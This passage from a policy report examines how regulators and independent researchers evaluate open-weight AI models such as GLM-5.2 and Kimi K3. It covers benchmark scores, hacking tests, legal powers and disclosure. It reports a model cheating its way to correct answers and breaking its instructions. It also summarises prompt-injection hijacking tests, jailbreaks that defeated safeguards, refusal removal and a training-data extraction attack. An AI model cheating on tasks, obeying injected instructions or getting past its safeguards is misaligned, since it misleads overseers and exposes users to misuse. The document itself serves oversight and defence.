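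### GLM-5.2 beside closed models

CAISI ran nine capability tests. The table gives the scores for seven, in per cent.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite programs in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
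| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported bugs in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | Solve olympiad-level science problems | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 scored close to the closed models in mathematics and science, where all four models were near the top of the scale, but far behind them on the hacking tests and PortBench. A regulator that used only the easier public tests would have concluded that GLM-5.2 had caught up.

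PortBench is the only one of the nine benchmarks that CAISI keeps private, so developers can't train on its tasks. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. This result shows why a regulator needs some tests of its own, though it doesn't prove that Z.ai trained on public test questions, since PortBench also tests a different skill.

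CAISI ran the closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which an outsider can't do without the developers' help. A regulator therefore needs those developers' cooperation even to measure how far an open model trails the closed ones.

The scores also depend on how long each model could work. CAISI limited each model to 300 messages per ExploitBench task and to 1 million tokens on CTF-Archive and PortBench, counting input tokens at a reduced rate. An attacker with a private copy can let it run for much longer.

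### What 400 points means

CAISI combines results from many tests into a single scale, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, both in points, and finds the values that best fit all the results. If a model's ability is A and a task's difficulty is D, the model's chance of solving the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − A)/400))

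When A equals D, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task, so its odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are 1:1. A model 400 points stronger has ten times the odds on the same task, or 10:1, which is a chance of about 91%.

| Chance of solving a task | Chance for a model 400 points stronger |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes 400 points as a tenfold increase in the probability of solving a task. That is nearly right for very hard tasks but impossible when the weaker model already solves the task half the time.

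The scale lets CAISI compare models that haven't taken exactly the same tests. CAISI fitted the scale for overall ability to 15 benchmarks and 35 models, and made a separate one for hacking. GLM-5.2 scored about level with GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) in overall ability and with Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) in hacking. The lag was therefore about six months overall and four months in hacking. The hacking figure is close to AISI's estimate.

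The method's main weakness is that it reduces each model's ability to a single score. A model that is excellent at browser attacks and poor at everything else could get the same hacking score as one that is fairly good at all kinds of attack, though the two would be useful to different attackers. The score also doesn't measure harm. A regulator still has to decide which tasks matter, and no formula can determine how many points are too many.

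### Hijacking, refusals and the missing test

CAISI next tested whether outsiders could hijack GLM-5.2, when it worked as an agent, by hiding instructions in material it read, such as an email, a calendar entry or a document. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. CAISI also used software that searches for new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This part of the assessment mostly concerns the safety of businesses that use the model and gives little evidence of what a criminal could do with it.

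The safeguard tests are more relevant to misuse. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as planning sabotage or developing an attack program. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building a working attack with no stated malicious purpose, so a criminal could get the same help by leaving the purpose out.

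GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI recorded whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. The assessment therefore doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 could help someone make a biological weapon.

CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its trained-in refusals removed, although it warns that people who run the model themselves can remove them. It therefore describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. The missing test may matter little for hacking, because GLM-5.2 refused none of the ExploitBench tasks, though further training could still make it better at them. But it could matter a lot for biology, because gpt-oss went from scoring zero on one test to beating human experts after OpenAI altered it.

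The strength of a model's refusals can also change from one version to the next. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and report that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. For an open-weight model, though, a regulator shouldn't spend much time measuring how well refusals resist clever prompts, because the attackers it worries about most can remove the refusals.

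### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights were public

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. AISI and CAISI released a joint assessment between the two dates, on 23 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
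| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Average progress on The Last Ones, out of 32 steps | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models had done so in six and seven of ten. One success still matters because an attacker can try many targets and needs only some attempts to work. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it a way in. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

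The assessment was narrower than that of GLM-5.2. AISI and CAISI ran only some of their hacking tests, citing specifics of the model's hosting setup that they don't explain. They placed Kimi K3 on the common scale using ExploitBench alone, so its position is less certain than the other models'. They also report no biology tests and no tests of a version with further training, which would usually require the weights.

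The joint assessment was still useful because it came out before the release had become irreversible. Official results for other leading models came later.

| Model | Weights public | Official assessment published | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July (CAISI) | 31 days after |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 23 July (AISI and CAISI) | 4 days before |
| GLM-5.3 | Late August or early September 2026 | 17 September (CAISI) | About two to three weeks after |
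| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 8 December (AISI) | 34 days after |

Neither institute could have delayed Kimi K3, whatever it found. If a government had that power, four days would leave little time to repeat a surprising result or hear the developer's objections. Testers would also need a private copy of the weights to measure what the model could do after other people modified it.

### Why GLM-5.2 has two official scores

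GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint assessment published less than a week later. The Decoder reports the second figure as 24.4%. The test has 41 tasks worth up to 16 points each, or 656 in total, so the difference is about 20 points.

Neither report explains why the GLM-5.2 scores differ, but the number of attempts is a plausible reason. The Japanese institute gave GLM-5.2 one attempt per task, after correcting its settings, and got 21.0%. Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* describes a method that pools three runs of each task and counts everything the model achieved in any of them. 日本時事新聞 reports that CAISI kept the best of three attempts when it tested GLM-5.3 and got about 9.8 points, while the Japanese institute got 8.34 from one attempt. If the joint assessment pooled attempts and CAISI's earlier report didn't, both GLM-5.2 scores could be correct.

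Pooled attempts are a better guide to misuse when an attacker can retry easily and unnoticed, for example on a private copy of a browser, while a single attempt is better when the first failure would set off an alarm. Regulators should publish both scores, along with the settings. A legal limit of, say, 23% on this test would have allowed GLM-5.2 on one of its official scores and blocked it on the other.

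### Computing power and staff

Running a large open-weight model takes powerful hardware but not an extraordinary budget. Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would require 12 chips. Servers usually hold eight, so a tester would need two. At $4 per chip per hour, the price used earlier for the older H100, renting both servers for three weeks would cost about $32,000.

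The tests themselves can be cheap. The Japanese institute estimates that running GLM-5.3 once through all 41 ExploitBench tasks would cost $679 at normal service prices. The model ran for a total of 74 hours.

Worst-case testing takes much more hardware, because the tester has to train the model as well as run it. By a common rule of thumb, retraining all of a model's weights takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, since the chips also have to store how each weight is changing. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so retraining it would take about 45 terabytes, the memory of roughly 320 H200 chips. Other methods train only a small set of added weights and need far fewer chips. They are enough to remove refusals, but a tester who used only them might underestimate the capabilities a well-funded attacker could add.

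Even CAISI has to get this capacity from outside contractors. In a March 2026 notice, NIST said that CAISI "requires access to open-weight AI model hosting and inference services" (MeriTalk, *NIST seeks industry to host AI models for national security reviews*). The notice asked for contractors who could host new models rapidly, according to CDO Magazine's *NIST Seeks Industry Partners to Host Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). A standing contract makes sense, because a regulator that starts buying computing power after a model is released may lose weeks to procurement.

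Regulators can get chips more quickly than they can hire skilled staff. The Japanese institute needed people who would question an odd score and read the logs to find out what had gone wrong. A worst-case test also needs specialists in hacking and biology who can judge the results, and engineers who can train very large models. AI companies pay these engineers far more than governments usually do.

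### Secure facilities and private tests

A regulator that trains a model to be as dangerous as possible must keep the altered weights secure. It needs isolated machines, strict control over who can copy the weights, and a rule for deleting them afterwards. A good test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain classified information, so the people who write and mark it need security clearance.

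The United States divides this work among agencies. CAISI leads the unclassified evaluations and works with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses CAISI's new name. CAISI's reports don't disclose whether another agency has done a classified test of the same model. It is reasonable to keep the details of a weapon secret, but a regulator that restricts a model based on a classified test should at least show the evidence to a judge.

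For less sensitive subjects, private tests mainly prevent developers from training on the questions. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, so a model's training data may include descriptions of them, or even working attacks. The Japanese institute points out that its results therefore can't show whether GLM-5.3 worked out an attack or reproduced one from its training data. The distinction matters less to an organisation that hasn't fixed those flaws than to one worried about unknown ones.

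Open weights make it easier for regulators to keep their test questions private. A regulator that tests a closed model through the developer's service has to send its questions to the company, which could keep them. If the regulator can download the weights, the questions stay on its own machines, and it can reuse them on the next model.

### What the weights don't reveal

Only the developer can provide some important facts, such as its training compute, data filtering, internal test results and plans for the next release. A regulator that wants to test a model before release needs advance notice, a copy of the near-final weights and information about any later changes.

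A model's capabilities can change substantially between versions. AISI found that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that its estimate of what the best models can do may change without a new model release. An official result should therefore identify the exact files the regulator tested.

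This is a bigger problem for open-weight models because anyone can make a new version. A regulator could not test all of the 170,000 or more derivatives of Qwen, but it could test the most popular ones. Testing a hundred would cost about $68,000 if each cost as much as GLM-5.3 did on ExploitBench, but most would cost less because they are much smaller.

To choose those hundred, the regulator needs data from hosting sites on downloads, which model each derivative comes from, and when copies appear under new names. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, NIST used public download counts to measure the spread of DeepSeek's models and found an increase of nearly 1,000% since January of that year. These counts can show growing interest in a model, but not who runs it or for what purpose. Companies that sell access to open models could report how much each one is used without revealing anything about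 individual customers, though the regulator still wouldn't see private copies.

### Incident reports

Regulators also need to know what happens outside the laboratory. The developer of an open-weight model often can't tell them, but victims, hosting companies and security firms sometimes can. The Japanese institute cites reports of attackers who installed open-weight models on cloud accounts they had taken over. The account's owner or the cloud company might find the files long before the model's developer heard about the attack.

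A useful report would name the model and version, and state whether the attacker had altered the model, where it ran, and which parts of the attack it carried out. The FBI's warning about Artex didn't establish where the models ran, so it couldn't show whether a hosting company could have stopped the attacks.

The EU could collect much of this through an existing system. Its NIS2 directive requires hospitals, energy companies and many other organisations to report significant cyber incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. National authorities could add a few questions about AI to the form. The final report, due a month later, would be a better place for them than the earlier notices, because many victims wouldn't know the answers, especially in the first days.

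The US government agency NIST has published practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI. It is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift, which is how much a model improves what people can do. Uplift tests compare people who have the model with people who don't, so they come closer to measuring marginal risk than benchmarks do. But they are slow because testers must recruit and supervise participants, and most would finish only after the weights were public.

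The Japanese institute proposes that companies also use test results when deciding which security flaws to fix first. If an open-weight model has built a working attack on a flaw, a company that uses the affected software could check whether it has installed the fix. The institute hasn't yet tested whether this leads to better decisions. It also warns companies not to postpone a fix just because a model failed to exploit the flaw.

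### What the AI Office has

The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers to obtain information than AISI or CAISI, which depend on developers' cooperation for anything that isn't public. Three articles of the AI Act matter most for testing.

Under Article 90, the Act's scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must include its reasons and a contact for the developer, which could be hard to provide when the developer is anonymous. The panel can have up to 60 members, who could examine published weights themselves if they were given the necessary computing hardware.

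Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. This is how it can get facts that the weights don't reveal, such as training compute. The power is less useful for models that qualify for the open-source exemption, because their developers may never have written the technical documentation.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can do this for either of two purposes:

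- to check whether a developer complies with the Act, if the answers under Article 91 weren't enough;
- to investigate systemic risks, if the model is in the systemic-risk tier.

The Commission can require access to a model and its source code. Even for an open-weight model, this power is useful for obtaining material the developer hasn't published, such as an earlier version that doesn't refuse requests. But the Commission can't use it to investigate systemic risks from a capable model below the compute threshold, such as DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, until it designates the model as having systemic risk.

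Nothing in these articles stops AI Office staff from downloading published weights and testing them informally, as anyone else may. But the Commission must follow the formal procedure before it can require a developer to reduce a risk. It would be sensible to test every leading open model informally within days of its release and start a formal evaluation if the results are alarming.

The AI Office's resources are much less impressive than its powers.

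| Need | What the AI Office has | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Money for contractors, and publicly funded supercomputers in Europe | Guaranteed access within days of a release |
| Staff | 36 people in its evaluation unit in July 2026 | Enough specialists to test several releases at once |
| Secure facilities | Power to appoint outside experts | Agreements with national laboratories that can handle secret material |
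| Private tests | Power to commission them | A stock of tests that it controls and regularly replaces |
| Developers' data | Article 91 requests, backed by fines | Influence over developers with no business in Europe |
| Copies and derivatives | Public download counts | Regular data from hosting sites and companies that sell access |
| Incident reports | Reports from developers of models with systemic risk | Reports from hosting companies and victims that name the model |

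In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with testing, in areas including weapons, hacking and loss of human control. That would pay for many tests like CAISI's but only a few worst-case tests on the scale of OpenAI's, which assumed an attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing. AISI's budget at the time was about £66 million a year.

The AI Office could share this work with other testing bodies. CAISI, AISI and the Japanese institute have all run ExploitBench on Z.ai's models, and the EU belongs to the same international network as they do. If the members shared their test software and settings, they could catch each other's mistakes and spend more time on the altered versions that none of them has yet reported testing. For a formal case, the AI Office would still have to conduct its own evaluation under Article 92, but it could appoint experts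 who had already tested the model.

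## What do independent researchers and civil society need?

Government institutes test only a few of the leading open-weight models, and mostly for hacking. Universities, non-profits, security companies and journalists can download the same models, check the institutes' results and study harms the institutes ignore. But they have trouble getting information that isn't in the weights, paying for hardware and finding someone who can act on what they discover.

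### What outsiders can do with the weights

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- Black-box: the auditor sends a model questions and reads its answers.
- Grey-box: the auditor also sees some internal information, such as how likely the model considered each possible next word.
- White-box: the auditor can inspect everything inside the model and retrain it.
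- Outside-the-box: the auditor sees how the developer built, tested and deployed the model, including its code, data and internal results.

Customers of a closed service mostly have black-box access. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone white-box access, but the developer still decides what outsiders learn about how the model was developed.

Downloaded weights stay the same, so a second team can repeat a test on them years later. If a closed model gives a different result the second time, a researcher can't tell whether the first test was wrong or the developer changed the model.

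White-box access makes failures easier to find because an auditor can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the answer, instead of guessing which prompt will make a model misbehave. This is harder with text than with images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount, but researchers have found ways around the problem. Research on open weights can also reveal flaws in closed products. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 started as attacks on open models.

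Auditors can also look inside a model for evidence that a failure won't happen, which they can't prove by asking it a finite list of questions. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by matching their politics. An auditor could train a small program to guess a user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program fails, that is strong evidence that the model isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. Auditors will rarely get this result, though, because a capable model's internal activity usually reflects what users say about themselves. Methods for interpreting that activity are also still immature.

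*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it shows how a system behaves in practice, works with any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Once a model's weights are public, deeper access no longer risks leaking them. But researchers who want to know what a company's customers experience still have to question its chatbot, because the chatbot may have filters that the downloaded model lacks.

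### What the weights don't show

Training data is the most important omission from open-weight releases. In 2023, David Thiel at Stanford checked LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. He confirmed that it linked to more than 1,000 images of child abuse. He could do this only because the collection was public, since nobody can list a model's training images by reading its weights.

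Outsiders need the developer's own test results, which would save them work and show whether the developer saw a warning sign and released the model anyway. They also need the developer's training settings. Casper and colleagues say that developers can spend weeks or months finding settings that work for further training. An outside team that has to guess them may train the model badly and underestimate how dangerous it is.

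For records of use and incidents, researchers depend on hosting companies, victims and the police, much as regulators do.

Some of this information can't be made public, such as training data that contains personal details. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors examine confidential material in a secure room at the developer's offices, under confidentiality rules like those financial auditors follow. This would work for open-weight developers too, though they have little reason to agree unless a law requires it.

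### Tools for more than measurement

In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) studied what auditors use and what they lack. They held 27 interviews with 35 people at 24 organisations, including technology companies, universities, government agencies and newsrooms. They also collected 390 tools, counting checklists and statements of principle as well as software.

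The table shows how many tools were found for each part of an audit (some serve more than one part) and how public weights affect that part.

| Part of an audit | Tools | Effect of public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Finding harms to investigate | 43 | Makes it harder to see who uses the model and how |
| Setting standards | 184 | None |
| Getting information through the developer | 12 | Auditors no longer need permission to use the model, but still need it for data and records |
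| Collecting evidence independently | 42 | Auditors can run the model without an account |
| Measuring performance | 116 | Auditors can inspect and retrain the model |
| Communicating results | 2 | Other people can check them |
| Pressing for change | 13 | Nobody can correct every copy |

Auditors had too few tools for finding harms at the start of an audit and for getting someone to act at the end. Open weights help most with measurement, which already had many tools, but they make it harder to find harms and get them fixed.

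Some interviewees doubted whether popular measurement methods were valid, and developers of measurement tools were more likely than other tool developers to keep them proprietary. Ojewale and colleagues found no tools designed to clean and organise audit data, although one government auditor said that working out what the data meant was 90% of the job. They also found no public registry of audit reports.

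Ojewale and colleagues finished collecting tools in September 2023. Researchers have since built many more, and most of these are also for measurement. One is the tampering test that Hossain and colleagues ran on 21 open-weight models. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) presented the results to a general audience, a kind of communication that was missing in 2023. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a public tracker of how models behave as agents, on which open-weight models did worst.

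Developers still do most safety testing in private and have little duty to publish the results. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, complains that there are hundreds of public tests of what models can do but "almost nothing systematic" on whether they are safe, though that now seems slightly too strong.

A registry of audit reports would be cheap and especially useful for open-weight models. Each entry could identify the exact model files by their hash. A company choosing a model could then see every test of that version, including those by people the developer would never have invited.

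### An outside evaluation of GLM-5.2

In August 2026 the non-profit SaferAI published an outside test of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. SaferAI gave the model hacking tasks and biology tasks relevant to both medicine and weapons. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology.

For hacking, this fits AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months. Agreement between two groups makes the result somewhat more reliable, since either could have made a mistake in its setup. The biology result adds more new information, because CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 recorded how much the model answered but not whether its answers were correct.

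Opus 4.7's refusals left the hacking comparison incomplete. Unlike CAISI, most outside groups can't get a closed model's safeguards switched off, so they can test an open model more thoroughly than the closed one they want to compare it with. Developers of closed models could fix this by giving trusted evaluators a version that doesn't refuse.

Tests like SaferAI's don't have to be expensive to run. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) lists Z.ai's prices as $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. The model cost about $0.46 per task on the company's own tests, so a thousand similar tasks would cost about $460. The same money would pay for only ten of AISI's long attacks on a simulated network. Neither figure includes paying the specialists who write the tasks and judge the answers, which probably costs much more.

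SaferAI's test also can't show how much GLM-5.2 would help a real attacker. A model that never refuses may still give wrong or useless answers, and one that solves a task in a laboratory may fail against a defended system. Only a study that compares how people perform with and without the model could measure how much it helps them.

High scores can also mislead. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 in the autumn and found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks. But in other tests it broke its instructions and reached some correct answers by cheating, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). This kind of error is hard to catch when evaluators publish only scores, so they should at least let other researchers read the logs.

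Few evaluators are neutral. Papadatos of SaferAI says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", and Fasano and colleagues, who found GLM-5.3's safeguards weak, work for a competitor. Their results may still be right, and with an open-weight model, anyone who doubts them can repeat the test on the same model files, as long as the evaluator shares enough of the method.

### Legal protection for researchers

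Many of the people Ojewale and colleagues interviewed feared retaliation. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with Ad Observer, a tool that let volunteers share the ads they saw. Facebook first suggested that a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission had forced it to act, but dropped this claim when the commission called it inaccurate.

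American researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime. A federal judge held in 2020 that merely breaking a website's terms of service doesn't violate the act, and the Supreme Court narrowed it further in 2021. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy may not cover a researcher who looks for racial bias instead of security flaws, and it doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

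Open weights remove much of this risk because researchers who run their own copy need no account and don't access anyone else's computer. A permissive licence such as MIT also lets them alter the model and publish the results. But in many countries, researchers still commit a crime if they generate sexual images of children, even to test whether a model can make them. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting approved organisations run such tests. Other governments should consider the same exception, with strict rules on who may run the tests and how they destroy the images.

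A more general remedy is a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith. It would protect researchers who avoid unnecessary harm, handle personal data carefully and report serious flaws. It should cover research on discrimination and abuse as well as security.

The EU's Code of Practice offers independent evaluators limited access and protection. Signatories promise them free access to models with systemic risk, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data. A signatory can normally delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days.

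Publishing the weights provides only part of the access the Code describes. The developer may have an internal version that was never trained to refuse requests, and giving it to evaluators would save them the work of removing the refusals. More seriously, the Code's commitment to provide this access binds only the companies that sign it, and Moonshot and Z.ai were not on the first list of signatories.

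Developers that grant access voluntarily can also favour sympathetic evaluators. Z.ai chose the security partners that got early access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios. One auditor complained to Ojewale and colleagues that companies usually admit people "willing to say nice things". Under the Code, signatories publish their criteria for judging evaluators' applications, which makes favouritism easier to spot.

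### Reporting a flaw in thousands of models

Suppose a university team finds that an odd string of text makes a Qwen model ignore its instructions. People have made more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen, and many probably inherit the flaw. The team can tell Alibaba, which can correct its next version. But Alibaba can't correct the derivatives and doesn't know who makes or uses most of them.

A flaw in ordinary software gets a public identification number, and coordination centres can warn affected companies before anyone publishes the details. AI models have no comparable system in general use. The AI Office accepts complaints, but these don't automatically reach the people who built on the model.

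*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three changes. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaws and protect the people who submit them. A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

The shared system matters most for open weights. Hugging Face's model pages often list the model that a derivative came from, so the site could warn the makers of all known derivatives of a flawed model, as well as the companies that host them. Developers of closed models should get the warning too, since attacks found on open models sometimes work on closed ones.

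After a warning, a hosting company could filter the string within hours, and a hospital could switch models. But the warning wouldn't repair existing models. Someone who fine-tuned the old Qwen would have to repeat the work on the corrected version, and many hobbyists wouldn't bother. People with private copies, or with derivatives whose makers hid that they were based on Qwen, might never hear about the flaw.

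### Paying for hardware

GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). Running the full version would take at least 11 Nvidia H200 chips, but the compressed version that CAISI used fits on one server with eight. At $4 per chip per hour, using that server for a week would cost about $5,400.

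Researchers can avoid this cost by paying a hosting company for each request, but then they have only black-box access. Retraining all the model's weights would take about 12 terabytes of memory, using the earlier estimate of 16 bytes per parameter. That would require at least 86 chips, or 11 full servers, and cost about $8,400 a day. A university might afford a few days of this for an important project, but most civil-society groups couldn't.

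Governments can help by giving researchers time on public supercomputers, as the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot and the EU's supercomputing programme do. These programmes mostly award time through applications, which suits planned experiments better than audits of newly released models. They could reserve a small share of time for urgent audits and decide on those requests within days.

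The other way is to host a model centrally and let many researchers share it. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project at Northeastern University with US government funding, hosts large open models and lets researchers inspect and alter their internal activity remotely. A service like this is much cheaper than giving every team its own servers. It should include the leading Chinese models, since many businesses and attackers use them.

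### Can published tests help attackers?

Critics of open testing object that publishing an attack also shows others how to carry it out. For closed models, researchers usually wait before publishing. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found that they could make ChatGPT output text from its training data by telling it to repeat a word forever. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

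Delaying disclosure of a flaw achieves less with open weights because the developer can't fix the copies people already have. Hosting companies could still use the time to add filters, so a short delay makes sense when the flaw affects their customers. A long delay mainly keeps users from learning about a risk they already face.

A better approach is to ask how much risk each part of a publication adds beyond what is already public. Reporting that simple methods can remove a model's refusals adds almost no risk, since people have already published such methods and thousands of altered models. Publishing a dataset that teaches a model to design pathogens could add a lot. OpenAI sensibly published its results from altering gpt-oss but not the altered weights.

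Other researchers can't check a result if the method is secret. A developer could also hide any embarrassing test by calling it too dangerous to publish. Evaluators who withhold a method should give it to at least one independent institute that can repeat the test and publish its verdict.

### Harms that capability tests miss

Tests for weapons or hacking abilities would not flag a model that generates realistic images of people, because the harm comes from how people use it. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that open image generators had already added to the risk of sexual images made without consent, and later research shows how large the problem became.

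*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins and colleagues, Oxford Internet Institute, 2025) counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict particular people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the people depicted were women. Some were celebrities, but others had small followings on social media. A user could make a variant from as few as 20 photographs in about 15 minutes. Many variants were intended for making sexual images, but the download counts don't show how many images people made or how many of those were sexual.

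In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images and gets them removed, found 20,254 AI-generated images that users had posted on one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged almost 3,000 to be illegal. The charity warned that offenders can download everything they need to make such images, then work offline, where nobody can detect them.

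Closed services cause the same kind of harm. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that xAI's Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. xAI restricted the feature after a public outcry, but nobody could restrict the variants in the Oxford study once people had downloaded them.

Regulators need this evidence because a developer's tests can't provide it. To collect it, civil-society groups need data from hosting sites on variants that depict real people, including how often users download and report them. They also need money for hotlines and the staff who review the images. Ojewale and colleagues' interviewees wanted affected people to help decide what auditors investigate, but warned against consulting them just for show and called for fair pay.

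Other groups test political and social harms. EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* gives Z.ai's GLM-5 an overall score of 63 out of 100. The model scored 96 for resisting propaganda and other political manipulation, 82 for resisting authoritarian bias and 73 for respecting human rights, but 0 for resisting false versions of history. The overall score matches the average of the four, so a buyer who read only that number would miss the zero. That zero should matter far more to a school choosing a history tutor than to a software company.

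The quality of tests like this also depends on who writes them. The Combating Terrorism Center wants specialists in each subject to build public safety tests. This makes sense for terrorism, and equally for elections or domestic abuse. The language of the tests matters too. Ojewale and colleagues found mostly English-language tools from Western organisations, while governments in Thailand and Uganda have built national models on Qwen. Local groups could test those models in the languages people use, and testing funded by a small grant would probably reveal more than another benchmark in English.
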